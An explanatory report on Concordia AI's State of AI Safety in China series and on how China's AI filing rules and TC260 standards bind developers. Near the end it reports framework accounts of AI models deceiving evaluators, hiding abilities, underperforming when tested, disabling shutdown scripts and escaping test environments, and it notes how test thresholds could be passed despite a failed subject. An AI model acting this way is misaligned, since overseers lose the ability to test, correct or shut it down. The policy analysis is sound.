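# Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China Reports and How Far China's AI Rules Bind Developers

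## What are Concordia AI's reports, and which Chinese rules do they follow?

Concordia AI (安远AI), a social enterprise in Beijing, has published four reports titled *State of AI Safety in China*, in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. It wrote the first to help fill a gap in what people outside China knew about how Chinese officials, companies, scientists and the public regard the dangers of advanced AI. Regulation is one of the series' main subjects. China began writing binding rules for particular kinds of AI in 2021, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of them. The rules are public, but it is harder to see how they work in practice because much of that happens between a developer and an official.

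### The organisation and its ties

Brian Tse founded Concordia and is its chief executive. Kwan Yee Ng oversees its international work and is a listed contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. The organisation was called Concordia Consulting when the first report came out. It now advises on policy and publishes a newsletter and translations of Chinese experts. It has also run a fellowship in AI safety, and since July 2026 it has offered a second version of a platform that tests leading models for severe risks. The newsletter and year-end reviews are separate from the reports, so statements in them are not the reports' findings.

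In the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), Concordia AI describes itself as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group". It discloses that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, calls this a potential conflict of interest, and says that none of the money was related to the report. It doesn't name the companies or give the sums, so readers cannot tell whether any of the clients build the models that the report discusses.

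A group like this has few other sources of money. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains that foreign nonprofits must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, whose bank account handles the funds for temporary projects. Since 2023 the Charity Law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. The same article cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". This isn't evidence about Concordia's own finances, but it makes consulting fees less surprising.

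Concordia's working relationships probably matter more than its income. It holds the post of deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, which four central government departments oversee. The 2024 edition rates that committee the alliance's most active on frontier safety. The report lists the post among Concordia's activities in its closing pages, not beside the assessment.

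Each summer Concordia also hosts a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which has backing from China's top leaders. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference, and Concordia AI (2024) reported that its forum there brought together Chinese and foreign scientists. In 2025 Concordia AI's *Special Edition* newsletter remarked on the conference's "high-level central government backing". Xi Jinping gave the keynote in 2026, and DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University roundup, treated this as a sign of how much the government cares about the subject. Concordia released that year's report three days before the conference opened.

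Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab together wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article, discusses the framework and calls the lab state-backed. Concordia's reports also measure this partner's output. According to EconoTimes, the 2026 edition credits the lab with co-authoring roughly one in ten of China's frontier safety papers.

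Concordia also has American ties. In October 2026, a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety, according to Politico reporting cited in Maxwell (2026), *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. Tse and Ng said the talks on the trip covered Chinese research, safety worries and a possible coordinated slowdown. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

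The 2024 report gives some reason to think that these ties do not bias the reports much, because Zhou, Ng and Tse make criticisms in it that a mouthpiece would not. They write that Shanghai AI Lab claimed to have reduced "reward hacking" (when a model exploits flaws in its training signal) without explaining how it measured success. They find DeepSeek's concrete safety measures lacking. They call Ant Group's claim that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff work on ethics difficult to verify, and they see no apparent focus on frontier safety among China's top leaders. But their criticism is always that Chinese institutions do too little about catastrophic risk. They treat political censorship of chatbots as a compliance matter and do not judge it.

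China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and advises on policy, has an obvious reason to avoid that argument. Its reports are silent about the purpose of the rules, and readers can reasonably give that silence less weight than the reports' account of what the rules contain.

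### Four editions

Concordia AI's newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #4* confirms that the first edition appeared on 23 October 2023. The report runs to about 160 pages and covers domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert opinion, companies' safety practices and public opinion. Shortly afterwards, Tse handed it to other guests at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

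Jason Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote the second report, dated 14 May 2024. Its 107 slides cover the same six subjects as the first and mostly report what had changed in the half-year between them. Its sources are public: policy documents, scientific papers, company reports, speeches and a few polls, which the authors consider poor. Concordia also maintains databases of Chinese governance documents and safety papers. This method works well for rules that the government publishes, but it reveals less about what happens inside companies. The 2024 edition calls their internal ethics and governance practices "largely a black box".

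The main change of method in 2024 was in how Concordia surveyed research. It collected papers from April 2023 onwards on frontier AI safety with substantial Chinese authorship, then looked at the last two or three names on each, usually the senior researchers who guided the work. A group counted as "key" only if one of these researchers had at least three papers in the set. Under this stricter test, the list shrank from 13 groups to 11, even though output grew from 6 papers a month over seven months to nearly 15 a month over the next six. The set excludes safety work on smaller models, so it understates the total amount of safety research.

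The passage in the 2025 edition most relevant to regulation describes enforcement as "selective and uneven". The quotation is second hand, from *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China.

Concordia AI published the 2026 edition and an interactive website on 14 July, announcing them in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter in a post by Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad. According to EconoTimes, the report counts 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The increase from 11 groups in 2024 reflects rapid growth only if the criteria for inclusion stayed the same, and the change between the first two editions shows how much new criteria can affect the count.

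### What "safety" means in Chinese

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", which affects almost every official text that the reports discuss. English-speaking specialists usually separate the two. Zhou, Ng and Tse define AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protection of the systems themselves against attack. The phrase 人工智能安全 covers both, and they translate it as "safety/security" when the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

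Chinese officials also use 安全 to refer to content security, which means keeping a model from producing politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful output. A Chinese announcement about AI 安全 may therefore concern bioweapons, stolen data or a chatbot's remarks about the Party, so a foreign reader can learn very little from counting how often officials use the word.

Concordia's 2024 report focuses more narrowly on frontier risks, meaning severe dangers from the most capable general models and from specialised systems in hazardous fields such as bioengineering. It leaves out the protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), data security, the physical security of laboratories, and autonomous weapons. It does cover a few topics that belong partly to frontier risks and partly to the excluded areas, such as the use of AI to mount cyberattacks or develop biological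 weapons, and the resistance of models to deliberate manipulation. The reports therefore judge China's rules by a standard that the rules' drafters mostly did not have in mind. This is fair, but rules that are not aimed at frontier risks are not necessarily weak.

### Layers of governance

Concordia AI sorts Chinese AI policy into five layers. *AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* (2025) lists them in the same order as the 2024 edition. In *AI Policy in China*, an October 2024 talk based on the 2024 edition, Ng says the layers run from harder measures to softer ones.

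The highest level is national guidance, which consists of speeches, plans and Party resolutions that set priorities for ministries. Ng's example is the Party's "third plenum" of July 2024, which called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Official study materials, with Xi among the editors, list AI safety alongside biological security and natural disasters. Such guidance does not bind companies, but it shows regulators where they will have support.

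The next layer is national regulations and policies, including the binding rules on companies. A general AI law would also belong here. The government announced plans for one in June 2023, and scholars have since drafted their own versions. But Ng reported that a senior official of the national legislature seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local trials. However, Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that officials recently announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI.

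Science and technology ethics reviews form a third layer. They apply during research and development, so in principle they are the only layer that covers a model while its developer is still building it. The government finalized the review procedure in autumn 2023. According to the 2024 edition, little information had emerged by May 2024 about how companies and institutes carried it out.

Voluntary standards come next, many of them from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Developers may still have to follow them in practice. Zhou, Ng and Tse expected TC260's February 2024 document on generative AI to guide the security assessments that the binding rules require, which would leave developers who need to pass an assessment little choice but to follow it.

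Finally, the reports cover local policies. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, the three main AI hubs, had all issued policies on large models or artificial general intelligence by May 2024. These mostly promote the industry, with some provisions on testing and ethics. Concordia follows them because the central government often tries a policy in the provinces before adopting it nationally.

### The binding rules

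China has regulated AI one application at a time. Ng names the first three sets of rules in the table and says they have focused on social stability and data security. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the latest set.

| Subject | Date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | In force 1 March 2022 | Users may switch off personalised recommendations; services able to sway public opinion must enter their algorithms in a CAC registry |
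| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and other synthetic media) | In force 10 January 2023 | The registry extends to tools that generate or alter text, images, sound and video; providers must label output that could mislead |
| Generative AI (the Interim Measures) | Issued July 2023, in force 15 August 2023 | Providers answer for the output of services they offer to the public in China; many must pass a security assessment and a filing before launch |
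| Content labelling | In force 1 September 2025 | AI-generated content must carry visible labels and hidden markers in the file's data |
| AI companions | Draft December 2025, final version 2026 | Rules for chatbots that simulate a human personality and emotional bond, with a ban on virtual partners for minors |

All five rules apply to a service and its effects on the people who use it. The Interim Measures do not cover a model that a company develops and uses only in-house. According to the 2024 edition, the government relaxed the Interim Measures in mid-2023 after companies objected to a restrictive first draft. The report still concludes that the rules impose meaningful compliance costs that developers in most other countries do not face.

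The 2023 edition's main finding was that China had built powerful domestic governance tools, above all the algorithm registry and the safety and security reviews, but was not using them against frontier risks, though it could do so later. Ng explains that developers already assess their own models and submit the results, so if regulators began to worry, for example, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they could require a test for that in the same submission.

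The argument is sound on procedure, since adding a requirement to an existing process takes much less time than passing a law. It is less convincing on expertise, because a registry doesn't supply the specialist knowledge or the difficult experiments needed to judge whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a weapon. Checking the content rules is easier, since an official can read a sample of a chatbot's answers and see whether they break the rules.

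Seven months later, Zhou, Ng and Tse reported no new binding regulation on frontier AI. The two sets of rules China has added since then address deception, through labelling, and emotional dependence on AI companions. Officials have become more explicit about the gravest dangers in non-binding policy documents. The most recent, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026, names loss of control as a risk, as Thorbecke points out.

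## What must a developer do before launching a chatbot in China?

Before launching a public chatbot in China, a company must assess its model, send the results to the CAC's office in its province, let officials test the model with questions, and wait for provincial and national approval. This procedure is called 备案, or filing. Its legal basis is one sentence in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which requires providers of certain services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The sentence doesn't mention testing by officials or approval before launch, both of which the CAC added in practice. Outsiders know about these steps mainly through lawyers who guide companies through the process.

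*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, compares the official documents with interviews of several of these lawyers from between April and June 2024. The lawyers contradicted one another on some points but agreed that the procedure kept changing, so the details below may vary by company and year.

### Which services have to file

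Article 17 applies to generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials apply that phrase to almost anything the public can use. According to Bit Wise, it covers ordinary chatbots and image generators, whether people use them through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). Industry insiders said it sometimes extends to products only for businesses. Foreign brands need approval too. By November 2026, Apple Intelligence had completed a filing that extended it to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

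Systems that don't serve the public in China are exempt. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 official records and found that they leave out companies' internal use of AI, non-public research such as military work, and services offered overseas. Publishing a model's weights is not in itself a service to the public either, so whoever builds a public product with them must file.

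These exemptions leave a large gap for frontier risks, because a dangerous model can cause harm inside the company that built it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarizes an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan and notes that China doesn't require regular red-teaming of frontier AI (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

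### The steps to approval

The developer usually starts with the algorithm registry, which the CAC first set up for recommendation algorithms. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) includes news feeds, short-video suggestions, search rankings and online shopping in this category. The rules allowed a company to submit its details up to ten working days after launch, which suggests that the drafters wanted a record rather than a system of permission. Lawyers told Bit Wise that this step is still largely a formality. A company can register one model twice, as Baidu did with ERNIE, once for its consumer app and website and once as technology it supplies to businesses.

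The chatbot then needs a separate generative AI filing. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, call this a "dual filing" requirement, in which the developer files the algorithm with the national CAC and the generative AI service with the provincial CAC.

For the second filing, the developer submits its security assessment report, its service agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. The assessment follows a February 2024 TC260 document. That document's successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025.

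Before the launch, officials from the provincial CAC also question the chatbot themselves, using test accounts that the developer creates. Some lawyers said that the CAC hands this work to outside agencies, but Bit Wise couldn't identify the agencies. If the answers don't satisfy the officials, the developer fine-tunes the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests for, but all the insiders in the study agreed that content security is the top priority.

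Both the provincial office and the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) must approve the service, as Concordia AI explains in its review of 2024. How they divide the work is less clear. Some of the lawyers said provincial officials run their own tests, and others said these officials only forward the documents, so practice may vary by province. The provincial office then announces the approved service, and the national CAC adds it to a combined list. In its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC tells providers of launched applications to display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product page.

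A company needs only registration (登记) with the local CAC if its application directly calls someone else's model that has already been through filing. A bank can use this route for a customer service assistant, for example. Qian says review usually takes two to three months for such deployments and two to five months for newly developed models.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | What it involves |
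|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | Recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms, including those behind chatbots | National CAC | Mostly paperwork |
| Filing (备案) | Public generative AI services with a newly developed or adapted model | Provincial CAC, then national CAC | Security assessment, tests by officials, often several rounds |
| Registration (登记) | Applications that directly call a filed model | Local CAC | A lighter and usually shorter review |

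Concordia sometimes describes these procedures without clearly distinguishing them. Ng, for example, named the algorithm registry as the place for a possible test of whether a model will help with biological weapons. The test would fit better in the generative AI filing, where officials already question the model and can delay its launch.

### What the totals count

The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* counts at least 117 generative AI products and over 900 deep synthesis algorithms that companies had "registered" since August 2023. The first number covers filings and the second covers entries in the algorithm registry. A chatbot normally appears on both lists, so adding the numbers would count many products twice.

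Concordia AI reported 238 new filings in 2024, for a total of 302. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives official figures of 446 new filings and 330 new registrations in 2025. English-language reports often call both procedures registration. For example, China Daily (2025) wrote that companies had registered 538 services by the end of August 2025, but that was the number of filings.

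For 2026, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) quotes the CAC's totals as of the end of June, and the CAC's notice of 20 November updates the count to the end of October.

| Date | Filings, cumulative | Registrations, cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | at least 117 | no figure |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| August 2025 | 538 | no figure |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
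| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

New filings rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October 2026, local offices added 224 registrations, compared with 133 new filings, so most of the newest entries are applications that run on models the CAC has already approved.

The rising total shows that many companies complete filing, but the CAC publishes only successes, so the total can't be used to work out how many fail. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail because it can adjust its model and apply again, though some may keep doing this for a long time. The best evidence of how many models are missing from the total is an estimate by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which counted 305 models in China in May 2024 and found that only about 45% had completed filing. Academic institutions had built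 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them. Even if none of those 60 had filed, more than 100 others had not completed filing. These could have been waiting, stuck, abandoned, or intended for uses that need no filing.

The totals also seem to include services that have closed. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 124 new filings in July and August. Adding these and the 133 from September and October to the 988 in June gives exactly 1,245. Either no provider withdrew a service in those four months or, more probably, the CAC doesn't subtract withdrawals. The totals also exclude public services that never filed, and they don't show how long the successful ones waited.

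The most serious omission for anyone worried about frontier risks is model updates. Qian found that the records list families of models rather than individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share one entry. The CAC may review new versions privately, since it stays in contact with companies after launch. But the public can't tell from the list whether officials tested a much stronger model that now runs under an old filing number. The notice for September and October 2026 records a change to just one existing filing.

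Local politics also inflates the number of filings. According to Qian, dozens of cities pay companies 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Cities then advertise the results, as in the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Some companies may file a model mainly for the money, so the count is a poor measure of both innovation and how much regulation holds companies back.

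### Is the filing a licence?

Concordia AI writes in its review of 2024 that the process "resembles a licensing regime". Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, reached the same view, and Bit Wise quotes him describing regulators "withholding their official acceptance of registrations until they felt satisfied" with a model's safety and security. These accounts are not fully independent, since Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, but the lawyers' descriptions of test accounts and repeated rounds support them.

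The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues instead that China's AI law is strategically lenient. In Zhang's view, the rules give the public little protection and matter more as a signal to companies, investors and local officials that the state wants the industry to grow. Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms were now "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices, rather than obtain a licence before launch.

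Zhang and Concordia both point to the government's 2023 changes to the Interim Measures. Under the April draft, Fortune (2023) reported, companies would have had to submit their technology for an official security assessment before serving the public. The draft relied on a type of assessment from 2018 that involved the police as well as the CAC. It also required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate and their output was true, which no developer of a large language model could do. If a model produced banned content, the provider had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. The draft also included fines of up to 100,000 yuan.

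The final text of July 2023 was milder on each point. It limited the assessment to services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, and exempted research and internal use. It required providers to take effective measures to improve their data, whereas the draft had required a guarantee. It also dropped the draft's three-month deadline and fines.

Zhang takes these changes as evidence of a deliberate policy of leniency. The 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* agrees that they signalled support for developing more capable AI, but stresses the burden that remained. The disagreement is about how demanding the final rules are. Comparing their wording with the draft's can't settle it, because the wording makes the system look more lenient than it became. Article 17 refers companies to the filing procedure for recommendation algorithms, which allowed them to launch first and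 file afterwards, but the CAC then built a much stricter procedure on the same article.

Evidence from companies confirms that the rules caused delays, though some of it is weaker than it looks. Baidu's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company was waiting for government approval of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. In July, BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that ERNIE Bot and its rival SenseChat were still open only to selected users. A Nomura analyst said in the article that many companies couldn't test their products at scale because there was no formal regulatory framework. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, and the CAC's list dates ERNIE Bot's filing to 31 August. Baidu thus waited more than three months, but for most of that time it was waiting for the rules to take effect.

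Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that the CAC was conducting elaborate reviews of models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI, and says the need to control political speech is slowing China's progress. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) found companies under pressure to overtake foreign rivals while complying with increasingly complex rules. A review of two to five months is long for this industry, and it probably hurts newcomers most, because an established developer can keep an approved service running while it works on the next version.

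Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for what a filing costs in staff, legal advice and testing. The 2024 edition describes these costs as unusual internationally but doesn't estimate them. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and "reduce compliance costs for enterprises". A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thorough reviews for high-risk models only. In cities that pay for successful filings, the reward may cover much of a company's expense.

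Concordia's description is more accurate for a new public chatbot. Officials test the product before launch and can keep it offline until they are satisfied, so the process works as a licence, whatever the law calls it. The remark Zhang quotes may better fit the lighter registration procedure, which also runs through local offices. But Zhang's broader argument still holds, because a government can require licences and still grant many of them. The 1,245 approvals, local rewards and shorter route for applications all suggest that China's government wants companies to succeed.

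The filing also differs from the licences that people worried about frontier risks usually propose, because it depends on whether the public can use a service, not on what harm the model could do if misused. The same records therefore include DeepSeek's models and CivilGPT, Tongji University's model for civil engineers. Chinese scholars' drafts of a national AI law, which the 2024 edition compares, do include a licensing requirement for models with certain risky profiles.

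## What do the TC260 standards test, and do they cover dangerous capabilities?

TC260's standards test whether a chatbot's training data and answers contain any of 31 kinds of unsafe content, ranging from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. The list doesn't include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. No published Chinese rule requires developers to test for these frontier risks before launch, although Chinese officials now warn about them openly.

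### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment but doesn't describe one. TC260 described it in a technical document released on 29 February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Providers assess themselves against this document when they file. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, observed that the document gave the Article 17 assessment a clear standard. Companies that want approval need a report that officials will accept, and officials also use the document as a reference for judging safety.

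TC260 then turned the document into a national standard. A first draft appeared in May 2024, and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version on 25 April 2025, to take effect that November. The standard is formally only "recommended", but issue 21 of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, calls it a de facto requirement because providers must hand over their keyword lists and test questions before launch. The standard's introduction supports this reading, as it lists filing and registration as one of the standard's uses.

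The organisations that drafted the test include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, which also take it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies' involvement probably kept the thresholds at a level the leading developers could meet.

The 2024 document also leaves room for negotiation. A provider marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and if some are not met, the overall result is "partially met". The provider may describe how it will fix a failure, or prove that a different measure works equally well. If the provider does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report. The document doesn't specify what officials should do with a "partially met" result.

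The 2025 standard drops these instructions and instead sets out how to judge each item. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, comments that competition in the Chinese industry makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

### The tests and their thresholds

| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed | Place in the 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | No fixed size | No more than 5% unlawful or "unhealthy" content | Main text |
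| Training data, manual check | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable | Appendix |
| Training data, software check | 10% of the data for each type | At least 98% acceptable | Appendix |
| Model's answers, manual check and separate software check | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable | Main text (rate), appendix (sample) |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | Appendix |
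| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | Appendix |

These numbers are almost the same as in 2024, but most of them now have a weaker formal status. Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are in the main text. The rest are in appendices that the standard labels "for reference", so a company could in principle defend a different method.

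Developers draw the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which they write themselves and update monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 kinds of political and discriminatory content, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 kinds. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so developers can choose the subjects of the other 870 in a 2,000-question bank.

The refusal tests use two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to talk about China.

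Suppose a company wants to launch a Chinese text chatbot. Its staff read 4,000 items of training data and find 140 unacceptable, so 96.5% are acceptable. Software checks a tenth of the data and finds 98.5% acceptable, so the data passes. The chatbot's answers also pass, with 92% acceptable in the manual check and 91% in the software check.

The chatbot then refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 97%. But it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer, and the limit is 15, so it fails. Engineers retrain it to refuse less often. It now refuses only 9 of the questions it should answer, but it also refuses only 282 of those it should refuse, below the required 285, so it fails again. The company has to keep adjusting the model until it meets both requirements at once.

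A model can fail every question on one subject and still pass, a weakness that matters more for severe dangers than for ordinary content. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on terrorism, a model that gives unacceptable answers to all 50 loses only about 2.5 percentage points and can still reach 90%. The refusal test has the same problem. If its bank of 500 questions contains the minimum of 20 on a subject, a model could answer all 20, refuse the rest, and score about 96%. Officials might notice the pattern when they question the chatbot themselves, but the published thresholds would not reveal it.

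The standard requires companies to reassess a model after an important update and keep a record, which partly answers the concern about stronger versions running under old filing numbers. However, companies do the new assessment in-house, and the standard doesn't require them to send the results to the CAC.

### What counts as a violation

The 31 kinds of unsafe content fall into five groups:

- Eight violate "socialist core values". They include subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information.
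- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven violate other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

China Media Project argues that this system puts the regime's political security first. Its best evidence is a set of sample questions, which one of the main drafting bodies helped produce and the sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. The samples treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism. They also classify efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity".

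The researchers then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some but also promoted government initiatives. The researchers reached DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, so its answer probably came from the model's training rather than a filter in DeepSeek's own app. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) got a similar result from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but readily assessed Donald Trump.

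Chinese rules may not explain all of this behaviour. HRIC also cites a July 2026 study by Meta's Oversight Board, which tested ten leading models, including some from outside China. The models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive countries. Models can evidently learn some caution from their training data, even when no regulator tests for it.

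Most of the 31 categories are not political, and companies elsewhere also try to limit discrimination, privacy violations and the promotion of terrorism. But the appendix gives the political group extra weight. It suggests at least 200 filter keywords for each kind of content in that group, at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, and no minimum for the rest. The sample questions also show how an ordinary category can become political when applied. They are the best public evidence of what the drafters had in mind, since the CAC's own test remains secret. China Media Project's criticism therefore describes how companies and officials interpret the list better than it describes the list itself.

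### Frontier risks in the drafts

The 2024 document contains one sentence on frontier risks. It requires providers to pay close attention to long-term dangers, be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

Ng observed in October 2024 that the sentence came with no concrete tests. It also appears in chapter 4, while the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a developer could ignore the sentence and still report full compliance.

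The May 2024 draft of the national standard left the sentence out. Ng said it was not yet clear how the final standards would treat frontier risks, and that a separate TC260 framework, published that September, could indicate how standards bodies were thinking about them. The final text doesn't restore the sentence or mention deception, self-replication or biological and chemical weapons. It adds provisions on backdoors and on models that run on a user's own device, but the backdoor checks protect a model against attackers and don't measure what harm the model could help someone do.

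A developer might include a request for weapons instructions under an existing category, such as terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws". The test would then check only whether the model refuses a direct question, not how much real help it could give to someone who rewords the question or removes the model's safeguards.

### The Governance Framework

TC260 has dealt with frontier risks mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. Version 1.0, published on 9 September 2024, listed risks including AI that helps people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and, in the extreme, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares that version to a declaration of principles.

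Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Geopolitechs likens it to an instruction manual because it contains more than 30 measures for the stages from development to use, and technical steps such as kill switches. It also introduced a principle on preventing loss of control. In China Daily, Shanghai AI Lab researcher Wang Yingchun called the change a "major leap". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that the framework was not binding but might preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

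TC260's current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more explicit. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and could develop beyond what humans can predict and control. A section on unexpected behaviour describes models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or escaped a test environment and broke into real systems. The framework also covers AI agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

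Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) confirms that TC260 wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance, with help from one of the agency's technical centres. The CAC, which is responsible for filing, therefore knows about these dangers and has supported a detailed public description of them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that version 3.0 is a voluntary benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. But the 2025 standard, which companies already use for their assessments, contains none of the framework's material on these dangers.

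TC260's work on agents is the most likely source of new requirements. OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands and use files on a person's computer, spread quickly in China in early 2026 and prompted warnings from several government bodies. On 20 March TC260 announced a working group on AI safety (WG9), and in April it listed agent safety among six priorities for the year. Issue 26 of AI Safety in China reports that the group's chair, Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

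TC260 also published a 90-page study of agents, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI judged that the study mainly addresses near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, though it includes some measures to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene. Concordia disclosed in the same newsletter issue that it has joined WG9, so it now belongs to a body whose work its reports assess. Membership gives it better information but also a reason to present that work favourably.

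### Could regulators add frontier tests to the filing?

Concordia has argued since the 2023 edition of its report that China could apply its existing regulatory tools to frontier risks. Ng's example was that regulators could add a biological weapons test to the assessment if they became concerned.

The history of the standard supports part of this argument. Between 2024 and 2025, its drafters added checks covering backdoors, models on personal devices and every language a service supports, without any change to the Interim Measures. TC260 can also issue a technical document quickly. It released a draft of the 2024 document in October 2023 and the final version about four months later, whereas the national standard took 18 months from first draft to taking effect.

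But the CAC has had three years to add a frontier test, and there is no public sign that it has. The 2024 document was the only official text for the assessment that mentioned frontier risks, and its replacement dropped them. Officials could be asking about weapons in their own unpublished tests, though the insiders who described those tests in 2024 agreed that content security was the priority.

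Until recently, a lack of official concern could explain this record. Issue 24 of AI Safety in China summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

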